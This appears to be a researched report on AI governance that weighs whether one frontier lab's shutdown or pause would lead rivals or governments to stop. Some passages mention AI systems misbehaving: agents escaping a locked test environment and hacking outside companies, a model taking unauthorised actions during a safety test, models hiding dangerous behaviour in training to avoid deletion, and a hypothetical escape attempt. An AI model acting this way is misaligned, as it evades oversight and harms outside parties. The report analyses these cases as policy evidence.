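# Whether one lab's shutdown of a dangerous AI model would lead rivals or governments to stop

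## What it means for one lab to stop, and for others to follow

A company that finds one of its artificial intelligence (AI) models dangerous can withdraw it, cancel its release or stop training it, but other companies can keep building similar models. Whether one company's decision to stop would lead its rivals or governments to stop as well is disputed in AI governance. The question mainly concerns frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It was mostly hypothetical until recently, but there are now some real examples. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training more than once and held back a new model, and its rival Anthropic delayed training its next one.

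### Why switching off one model is not enough

When people first hear that an AI might be dangerous, many reply that its owner could just switch it off. Dahlgren, in *Just switch it off*, takes this to mean deleting the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. Deleting the files is easy, but someone has to notice the danger first, and Dahlgren points out that an advanced model might appear safe during training because bad behaviour would lead to its deletion. The rest of this section assumes that the lab does notice the danger and deletes the files.

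When one lab shuts down its model, everyone else's models keep running, and the knowledge of how to build such a model survives in published papers, among the lab's own staff and in rival labs that were working along similar lines. The switches that software firms now sell are also limited to the customer's own systems and can't stop a competitor's. MuleSoft, a part of the software company Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or an entire company account by blocking the credentials the agents need.

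If one lab stops and nobody follows, the delay depends on how far ahead of the others it was. Say the leader would reach some dangerous capability in March and the runner-up in June. If the leader stops, the capability arrives in June instead of March, but if only the runner-up stops, it still arrives in March. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a stop by one US lab would rarely delay a dangerous capability by more than a few months. A stop by all of them would rarely delay it by more than a year, unless Chinese developers stopped too.

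The sum is crude because it assumes that the remaining labs keep to their old speed. They might go faster by hiring the stopped lab's researchers and taking over its customers, or slower if they had been copying its methods. Still, the sum explains why so much of the argument is about what other people do next. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wrote that the world has to avoid loss-of-control accidents "anywhere on the planet". He treats this as a political issue, part of a "coordination problem".

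An off-switch for the whole field would take more than deleting a model. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon described it as the ability to make agreements to stop pushing the frontier, verify that everyone keeps them, and enforce them. Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, added, "We're not there yet." Part of the off-switch might be built into hardware. Axios cites a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would not run without a valid operating licence.

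### Four acts that people call a shutdown

The word "shutdown" gets attached to acts that have little in common:

- withdrawing a model in use, so that customers can no longer reach it;
- cancelling a release, so that a trained model never reaches customers;
- pausing training, so that one or more models stop improving for a time;
- closing the company.

A lab that withdraws a model in use immediately loses revenue and breaks whatever its customers built on the model. The withdrawal is also public, since every user finds out the same day. However, the lab normally keeps the weights and can restore the model later. Many companies would rather restrict a misbehaving model than remove it, as Microsoft did when it restricted Bing Chat in 2023.

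When a lab cancels a release, no customer loses anything, but the lab forgoes the sales, and perhaps its place in the market, after paying for the training. Outsiders learn of the decision only if somebody tells them. One such decision became public in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

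A lab that cancels a model's release on safety grounds could still use the model internally to build a more capable successor. Labs now use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase.

A training pause is the hardest of the four to see, because existing products keep running and the pause affects models that the public hasn't heard of yet. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *急踩刹车* (roughly, "slamming on the brakes"), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to ship a new model soon and that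 the pause would affect later ones. Some online commenters asked what evidence would let a user verify the safety work. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since, as Liu observes, outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart.

A pause is still expensive. OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the quarter to June, according to investor figures in the same report, and its revenue was growing more slowly than its shareholders wanted. Every idle week costs a company in that position money. But few people can see that cost, and rivals and governments can only respond to what they know about.

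If a lab closed entirely, its owners would lose their business and everyone would notice. No frontier lab has done this. Michael Dickens argues in *A frontier AI company should shut down* (2026) that one should, and drafts an announcement in which the company says it is too worried that it does not know how to make powerful AI safe, and does not want to be responsible for "building the thing that kills us all". But closing may remove less AI capability than it seems to. The lab's researchers would need jobs, and somebody would want to buy its weights and computing hardware. Unless the lab destroyed the weights and its staff left the field, a competitor would gain part of what it knew.

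### What counts as following

Others can respond to any of these acts by stopping comparable work, by slowing down, or by adding safeguards and continuing. Anthropic has recently slowed down in some cases and added safeguards in others, but it has not stopped comparable work.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model (the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of data) by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behavior matches what its makers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it applies any model that "advances the frontier" to research on making later models more capable. Both measures slow development. The company also uses embedded evaluators, outside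 inspectors with employee-like access to the lab, as a safeguard, but training continues while they watch.

Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a lab that loses six weeks has models that can handle tasks only about four-fifths as long as they otherwise could, and it reaches its planned level of capability six weeks late. Such a delay may be very valuable if the lab uses the time well, but it does not stop the lab from reaching that level.

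In this report, a rival or government follows a lab only if it stops comparable work because that lab stopped. Comparable work is work that would produce the same dangerous capability, so a rival that postpones a product launch while it trains a bigger model has not followed. Nor has a rival that would have stopped anyway, for instance after an accident of its own.

It is hard to establish that one lab's pause caused others to follow, because a lab often stops in response to a warning shot, an incident that shows a serious danger without causing a catastrophe, and others may be responding to the same incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*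 reports that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Anyone who became more cautious that summer could have been reacting to the hack, the pause, or both, and only a reaction to the pause would be evidence that one lab's example influences others.

Many disputes about whether a shutdown works come from counting slower work or new safeguards as success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a lab adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose the lab because of it, and other companies become interested in the practice. He thinks this effect is strong. If he is right, this is evidence that safeguards spread between labs while all of them keep building. It would be very little evidence about whether a halt spreads, because a halt takes away the business that the candidates were applying to join.

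Amodei would not regard this as a failure. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who believes that would mostly want good safeguards everywhere. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). By that standard, a six-week delay and a team of inspectors would help but be far from enough. The two could therefore agree on how rivals reacted and still disagree about whether the example had worked.

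### Who would have to follow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three American companies that lead the field in late 2026, do not plan to stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signers say that competition prevents any one lab from slowing down alone.

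Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow some months behind, and many of their best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. A lab that keeps its weights private runs the model on computers it controls and can end access by refusing users' requests. Once a lab publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without contacting the lab. People also share copies and retrain them for new purposes. The lab can delete its own files and take down the download page, but it has no list of the other copies and no way to access the machines that hold them.

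A lab that publishes weights therefore cannot take the first of the four acts. It can decline to publish its next model, stop training it, or close, but everything it has already released stays in circulation. A lab with private weights can end up in the same position if someone steals them, which is one reason Anthropic gave security as a purpose of its delay.

Only governments could compel a lab to stop. The American and Chinese governments matter most, because the leading developers are in their countries. In September 2026 President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI. He also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The agreement to share information does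 not halt development, though it might make a later halt easier to arrange.

### Three views

People who have thought about a lone shutdown hold, broadly, one of these views:

- The example would spread, because a company that gives up a fortune over a danger makes rivals and policy-makers take the danger seriously.
- The example would only change who leads, because rivals would carry on and the most cautious lab would have removed itself from the race.
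- The example works only if others have agreed beforehand to follow, because then each lab knows that its own stop will not simply hand the lead to someone else.

Dickens's essay reflects the first view, while Anthropic has supported the other two. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but warned that unilateral or poorly coordinated slowdowns could backfire (Arab News, *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*). According to Fortune (2026), its condition for a pause was that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to "agree to stop under the same conditions".

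Lifland's position falls in between. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the Americans are serious, followed by a hard attempt to negotiate an international deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the work resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

The views differ on what a rival would conclude from the news. It might infer that the technology is dangerous, that the lab that stopped was losing, or that its own methods are safer. They also differ on what a rival wants. A lab that would gladly stop if others did too behaves very differently from one that prefers to lead whatever the others do, even if both say publicly that they would like to slow down. Finally, they differ on whether an agreement must come before a shutdown. On the first view, a shutdown can bring about an agreement. On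 the third, the agreement has to come first, and a lab that stops too early may no longer have a frontier model to bargain with when talks begin.

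## The view that a visible shutdown would spread

Dickens published the most direct argument for this view on 15 June 2026. Safety-minded developers often excuse their work by saying that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing. Dickens doubts that everybody else would carry on as before if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it had found its own product "horribly dangerous". Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two online forums where many people share Dickens's fears about AI, then criticised the argument in detail.

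### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that nobody could ignore such a shutdown. Companies don't normally abandon a product that is making them rich, so people would want to know why this company had.

Next, policy-makers would start to believe the company. They now have some reason to doubt it, because a firm that warns about AI while selling it may only be advertising how powerful its product is. When Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a slowdown, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa: "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." A closure would be a costly signal, which people believe because it would be too expensive for someone insincere to send. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on Dickens's essay, guessed that closing one of these companies might cost a trillion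 dollars in lost value. Gooen was arguing against a closure, but a loss that large is also why people might believe the company.

Finally, the other labs would lose an excuse for continuing. Dickens counts at least three companies that have said, roughly, that they might prefer to slow down but others would "plow ahead recklessly". If one of them visibly stopped, the rest would have to consider that "coordination might be possible".

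Some leaders of AI labs have said they are open to slowing down. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that AI leaders at the same meeting thought slowing down would probably be better for everyone. OpenAI has since floated an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

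However, Hassabis was answering a question about *all* the others. Suppose five labs each promise to stop once the other four have. If one closes, each remaining lab still has three active rivals, so its condition is unmet and it continues. A second or third closure doesn't change this. A chain reaction needs some labs with lower thresholds, such as one that would stop after a single rival had, another that would stop after two, and so on. None of the statements above commits a lab to stopping because a single rival has.

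Dickens claims less than the essay's title might suggest. Dickens writes that a shutdown would "probably not" lead directly to companies working together to slow down or governments passing sane regulation, but argues that it has a better chance than the present strategy of racing while doing some safety research on the side. Dickens also told commenters that there was minimal chance of any company taking the advice.

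### Whose shutdown would count

A closure works as a signal only if people believe the reason for it. On the EA Forum, a commenter, David T, expected that only OpenAI or Anthropic could get through to ordinary people and policy-makers, since most people would assume that any other AI company that closed was losing money or had fallen behind.

This is in tension with the advice in Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), which Dickens lists as an earlier discussion of the idea. Clymer writes for an imaginary responsible developer whose last resort, if its rivals keep racing, is to slow down alone and let them overtake it. Clymer calls this "self-destruction" and, much like Dickens, thinks it would make the developer's warnings more credible, because officials might otherwise see them as an attempt to hold back the leader while the developer caught up. But Clymer recommends self-destruction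 mainly to a lab that rivals are about to overtake decisively. Clymer thinks a lab still among the leaders should usually stay in the race, because it can keep doing safety research and acquiring computing power, and can always self-destruct later.

A reader of Clymer's plan gave perhaps a 15% chance that the important actors would listen if OpenAI, which the reader took to be in the lead, announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, shut down, and asked the other labs and the government to act. If Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek did the same, the reader thought the others would ignore it. These are one person's guesses, but the reasoning seems sound, and it is a problem for the view that a shutdown would spread, because the labs with the least to lose by stopping are also the ones whose stopping would impress people least.

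Anthropic was arguably the leading lab by mid-2026. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* dates its clear lead to Mythos and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, with Fable 5 heavily safeguarded for public use. The same post complains that the US government then singled the company out and effectively banned Fable 5. One LessWrong commenter on Dickens's essay worried that a closure would now look as if Anthropic were "throwing in the towel" in its fight with the White House. Another thought most of this effect would disappear if the company waited a couple of months for the dispute to drop out of the news.

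Several commenters wanted something less final than closure. Aleksei Khvostov proposed a public freeze, in which a lab starts no new frontier training runs but keeps serving its existing models and moves its resources into safety research. Khvostov asked whether the world needs "an exit from the company, or an exit from the race". Under a freeze, the lab keeps its safety staff and some of its revenue, and the public is less likely to mistake the decision for a bankruptcy. A freeze is a weaker signal, though, because the lab gives up less than it would by closing and outsiders can't easily see the freeze. The lab would need to let inspectors in for the signal to be much more credible than a press release.

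Attention could also do harm. The commenter JoshYou expected an extremely intense backlash that would turn technology executives, AI researchers and pro-business politicians against AI safety. As a precedent, JoshYou cited the OpenAI board's firing of Altman in 2023. Altman returned within days, but JoshYou said the episode hurt the technology industry's view of AI safety for about a year. If JoshYou is right, a shutdown could get all the attention that Dickens expects and still leave these groups less willing to listen.

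### Hinton, Bengio and the effect of a warning

In an earlier LessWrong debate about slowing AI down, one commenter argued that drastic unilateral action creates new political possibilities. The commenter cited Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, who began warning the public about its dangers in 2023. Hinton left Google to speak freely. The commenter thought this probably had a negligible direct effect on AI research but a huge effect on how seriously researchers and governments took the risk. Hinton's example had led the commenter to look harder at the arguments for AI safety and to try to move into that field.

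A scientist's warning resembles a company's closure in some ways. Both come from people who know the technology well and seem to be acting against their own interest, which makes the warning harder to dismiss. Both also avoid an objection that the commenter thought undermined labs like Anthropic, that they shouldn't be making the technology if it's so bad.

But Hinton had no product for a rival to replace. When a company closes, its competitors can take its customers and hire its staff, so they gain by carrying on and have a motive to argue that the company was wrong. Hinton and Bengio could also keep making their case for years, in interviews and to politicians, whereas a closed company mostly depends on other people to keep discussing its decision after the announcement.

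The labs' behavior after the warnings matters more than either difference. In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis joined hundreds of others in signing a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three of their companies then built far more capable models. ChatGPT, released only months before the warnings, must also have caused some of the change in opinion. The example is decent evidence that a sacrifice by a respected insider can change what people are willing to discuss, but it is no evidence that labs will stop in response.

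The same commenter suggested that a shutdown could also spread by making a line of research unfashionable. If OpenAI had never put so much effort into language models, perhaps nobody else would have scaled them up for many years. Another participant replied that these models were by then so promising that even if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all disappeared, the field would lose only a year or two before other labs took their place. That reply looks stronger now that there is so much more money in the business.

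### What if Anthropic paused alone?

The argument got more specific after Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported on 4 June. Anthropic opposed pausing alone because, it said, less cautious developers would carry on. A LessWrong contributor replied that this reasoning ignored how a lone pause would affect everyone else.

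The contributor imagined Anthropic halting capabilities work for three months, putting all its resources into safety, letting outsiders verify this, and asking other labs to join. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to do so, since Altman and Hassabis had both said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs might be less inclined to follow, but the contributor thought they could not catch up much in three months. China's government had shown some willingness to regulate AI, so a pause might even lead to serious talks.

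The contributor cited Mythos as a precedent. The model is very good at hacking, and Anthropic at first kept it from the public while selected organisations repaired their software. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. The contributor attributed her response more to Anthropic's restraint than to the model's abilities. The two influences seem hard to separate, and in any case, setting up an institute as a safeguard does not halt AI development.

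Other participants were doubtful. One said that Anthropic could pause unilaterally only once, and that doing so was very unlikely to set off a global pause. Participants also disagreed about who was close behind. One worried about xAI, Elon Musk's company, because METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had published no evaluation of its recent models. The contributor replied that a company close to the lead probably wouldn't be selling much of its computing power to Anthropic, and that Musk, who has often called superintelligence very dangerous, might cooperate if somebody got serious about pausing.

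The contributor probably underestimated the effect of a three-month pause. If the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the pause would use up most or all of Anthropic's lead. But the contributor also argued that it might not matter who led. If AI systems can solve the alignment problem for us, any leader will have them do it, because no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If the problem is very hard, Anthropic will fail like everyone else. This argument leaves out the middle case, where only a careful lab would succeed. Most people who want Anthropic to lead believe we are in that case.

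*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (2026), a fictional news story posted on 1 April, describes what happens after Anthropic stops training new models. AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value within two days. A bill to halt data centre construction gains three sponsors in the Senate and five in the House. Five governments call for emergency negotiations, and China expresses "deep concern". No rival stops, even though the story was written to show how much a lone pause could achieve. The fictional Altman praises Anthropic's conscience and offers its staff jobs, Musk makes a joke, and DeepMind asks its researchers about the risk.

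Readers found the governments' reaction too quick and too friendly, and the author later agreed that so many responses were unlikely to happen together or so fast. A sharper criticism was that the fictional Anthropic never shows anyone what frightened it. One commenter pointed to OpenAI's board, which accused Altman of lacking candour without producing proof and lost the dispute.

Thomas Kwa sketched a version that other commenters found more believable. Anthropic first tries every fix it can think of. When none clearly works, Amodei decides to pause indefinitely and announce it at once, to put the most pressure on other companies. Anthropic then learns through back channels that other labs are seeing similar misbehaviour in their own models, reviews its evidence with METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and presents it to its rivals. After that, Amodei takes a draft policy to Congress.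 This seems a much better plan, but much of what would persuade others in it is the evidence. If rivals stopped because their own models were misbehaving too, Anthropic's example might have added little.

### Why stop alone if coordination is possible?

One reader questioned Dickens's last step, that a shutdown would signal to rivals that coordination is possible. The reader asked why a company that believed this would stop alone. Rivals might decide that it had tried to get an agreement and given up.

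Another LessWrong commenter answered that the company might be sacrificing itself to create a Schelling point. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people settle on without any agreement because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in an unfamiliar city might both head for the main railway station.

This answers the objection as a matter of logic. A lab can think coordination is possible without thinking it likely, and somebody may have to go first. The lab may also have reasons that don't depend on its rivals. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, mentions a lab that refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else would do it anyway.

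The railway station works as a meeting point because both friends want to meet, but rivals may not both want to stop. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in which they would. Suppose a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country should rush too. If the competitor is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may well not be worth that. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to match the other's choice to stop or continue. Each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so a credible show of willingness to stop can make it more likely that both stop.

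That supports the Schelling-point reply, but only within limits. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a competitor that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever anybody else does. The example also has only two players. When one of five labs closes, the other four learn how seriously that lab took the danger, but each still has to guess what the remaining three will do.

The reply also depends on what other labs are expected to copy. Few boards will copy a rival by going out of business, but they might adopt a rule, such as a ban on training runs above a stated amount of computing power. A lab that had only frozen its work could add that it would start again after some months if nobody joined, while a closed lab would have nothing left to bargain with. The reply is therefore fairly strong for a freeze with a clear rule, among labs that already believe in the danger, but much weaker for the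 closure that Dickens proposes.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a large, public shutdown on safety grounds would lead at least one other frontier lab to stop comparable work, probably within months, and to give the first lab's decision as a reason. Labs that used to say they would slow down if others did would either slow down or find a new reason not to. Officials would hold hearings, write bills or open talks they had not already planned, and would cite the shutdown when they did.

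The response should also be stronger when the lab gives up more. A shutdown by a leading lab should influence people more than one by a lab that is behind, and a closure should influence them more than a two-week pause. A lab that publishes its evidence should also have more influence than one that keeps it secret. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 offers a small test because of its timing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that just days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. If example alone moves rivals, Anthropic should have changed its mind soon after the pause, and because of the pause rather than anything it found in its own models.

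If a leading lab gave up a fortune by shutting down a model and published good evidence of the danger, and its rivals accepted the evidence but hired its staff to keep building, that would count heavily against the view. A weak reaction to a pause that cost a lab little money would not refute Dickens, who was writing about a company giving up everything.

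## The view that a lone shutdown only changes who leads

Many people who fear AI as much as Dickens does still expect a lone shutdown to achieve very little. They think rivals would carry on, and the main lasting effect would be a different company leading the field. Anthropic made this point in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, writing that one lab could pause immediately, but that "it would change who the front-runner is" and would not create the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing.

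### Where the statement came from

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote the essay about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. They said AI could not yet do this but might be able to sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They partly relied on evidence from research sessions in which a human had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic's best model in April 2026 proposed a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for its best model in November 2025.

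Favaro and Clark think more time to prepare would probably be good, unless a slowdown simply let the "least cautious actors" catch up. Before Anthropic joined a slowdown, they would want proof that other developers near the frontier were slowing down too.

Anthropic had already applied this reasoning to itself. Earlier in 2026 it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued, according to Fortune. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to be transparent and to match rivals' safety efforts, but the company is much less constrained than it was under the old one.

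OpenAI also opposes leaving the decision to one company, but for a different reason. It published a report the day before Anthropic's essay arguing that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company with this view could cite it as a reason to continue if a competitor stopped and asked it to do the same.

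Anthropic's sentence contains two predictions that need different evidence. The first, that the front-runner would change, follows almost directly from how close the rivals are. The second, that no wider deliberation would follow, is a guess about politicians and the public. Dickens disputes it, and Favaro and Clark give no separate argument for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees with them and points to a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, which asked all labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Most signatories gave up nothing by signing, however, so the letter mainly shows that asking labs to pause doesn't work, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if a leading lab stopped.

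### How stopping could make things worse

The full argument goes further than Anthropic's sentence. If a leading lab stops, a rival will have a better model within months. Customers will switch to that model, and researchers who want to work on the best systems will move to the rival. The lab that stopped will then have little influence over how other companies build AI or what the law requires of them. The new leader may also be less careful, and the shutdown would then have made a disaster more likely.

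The evidence that rivals are close behind is good. Amodei is an interested party, but he made his estimate that American labs are a few months apart while explaining what his own company was giving up. Lotz reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. Staff at several competing labs also cite "intense competitive pressure" in their petition for an international slowdown, according to Axios. If Anthropic had stopped on the day it published its June essay, it would have faced GPT-6 Astra by early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes major gains by that model in science, coding and cybersecurity.

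There is much less evidence about customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow so much that customers leave. That is a plausible account of what they fear, but it doesn't count customers who left. Investors, at least, didn't react badly to a short delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced one, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially as the essay announcing the delay also contained other news, and nobody lost access to a product that day.

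The LessWrong contributor who imagined a three-month pause was more optimistic, and thought Anthropic had gained more than it lost by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for every legal purpose. Another participant doubted that a pause on all model improvement would help a lab in the same way. The comparison does seem poor, because the refusal did not make Claude any worse, whereas a lab that stops improving its models has a worse product than its rivals after a few months.

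The evidence about staff partly contradicts this view. In *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, an online discussion of a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, one participant counted around six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Others disputed how many had left over safety. A more cautious lab might attract people who left another lab because they thought it was too reckless. Researchers who mainly want to build the most capable models would probably leave a lab that had stopped building them, but no frontier lab has tested this yet.

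Amodei has some evidence that a leading lab can influence practice and law. After Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, he wrote that policymakers were becoming more open to action and that other companies were starting to accept positions Anthropic had held for years. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei. It is hard to know how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling to second or third place. A lab that stopped might also gain a different kind of influence, as Hinton did by leaving Google.

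Whether the next leader would be less careful depends on who it is. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would be an obvious candidate. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But OpenAI's agents caused the worst known incident of the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as similar but less severe. The difference in care between the two labs looks modest. The argument against a lone shutdown is stronger if the next leader would be a company that takes the danger less seriously than either, or a developer that publishes its weights.

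Even if all of this is right, it only shows what would be lost in a shutdown. To show that a shutdown would *only* change who leads, the argument must also show that the example would influence nobody, and Amodei believes that examples do influence people.

### The race to the top

Amodei's November 2026 essay explains why he thinks a safety-minded company should be at the frontier. Such a company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt and share detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee AI. It can also spread responsible practices through competition for staff. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of such a practice. When one accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in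 the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

He says the aim of this "race to the top" is to show that a responsible practice is possible and let market forces spread it, not to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also admits that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this is a bad bargain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to set an example, Anthropic induces other companies to race too, and that the safety standards it spreads are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example would have less force. If they are right, a lab could slow down enough to lose the lead and still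 keep some of its influence.

Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rival companies a false impression of how much the practice matters. Amodei doesn't identify the practices that spread this way, so outsiders can't easily check his account. When Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators, Amodei also called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same, rather than relying on example alone.

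### Why a rival might copy a practice but not a halt

Even if example is as powerful as Amodei says, it could lead rivals to let in evaluators without leading them to stop. The best explanation is that letting in evaluators is easier to copy than halting. A company that does so has to give the evaluators access and deal with what they find, but it keeps its models, customers and research plans.

The competition that pushes labs to copy a rival's popular practice would also discourage them from copying a halt. If Anthropic adopts a practice that recruits like, OpenAI loses some of those recruits until it adopts the practice too. But if Anthropic stops training, customers who want a better model next year and researchers who want to build one have one fewer lab to choose from. OpenAI gains customers and researchers by continuing to train, and it would lose that gain if it stopped too.

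This reasoning is convincing for a complete halt, but many measures fall between a team of evaluators and a shutdown, such as Anthropic's own waiting period. It lasts 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90, as Parekh notes. These figures suggest roughly how much delay Anthropic will accept alone, and how much more it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

Recruits could demand that labs halt training, just as they demand good practices. But the lab employees who want a slowdown have so far petitioned the US government rather than refusing to work for any company that keeps training.

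Dickens expects a bigger sacrifice to move people more, because it is more believable. Amodei's account of how practices spread implies the opposite for rivals, who should be less likely to copy an act the more it costs them. Both could be true of different people, since a very expensive shutdown might impress legislators while competitors gladly take the business.

### Would evidence of danger persuade the others?

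A lab that stopped could try to change its rivals' incentives by showing them why it was afraid. Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that even very clear evidence might not be enough. In his essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagines a company whose models do most of its research, and whose staff catch a model trying to escape.

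After an escape attempt, some employees would want to switch the model off. Others would reply that this was one strange event among a vast number of ordinary ones, and that the model might only have been imitating science fiction in its training data. They would also point out that the model was enormously valuable and that competitors were close behind. The company might then train the model not to repeat the behaviour and carry on. If people who saw the attempt could react like this, a rival who only heard about it would find it even easier to dismiss.

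When OpenAI's agents did get out in July 2026, the company reacted more strongly than the people in Shlegeris's story, with its two-week pause. Mowshowitz quotes Altman telling the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. So developers will sometimes stop for a while when they catch their models misbehaving.

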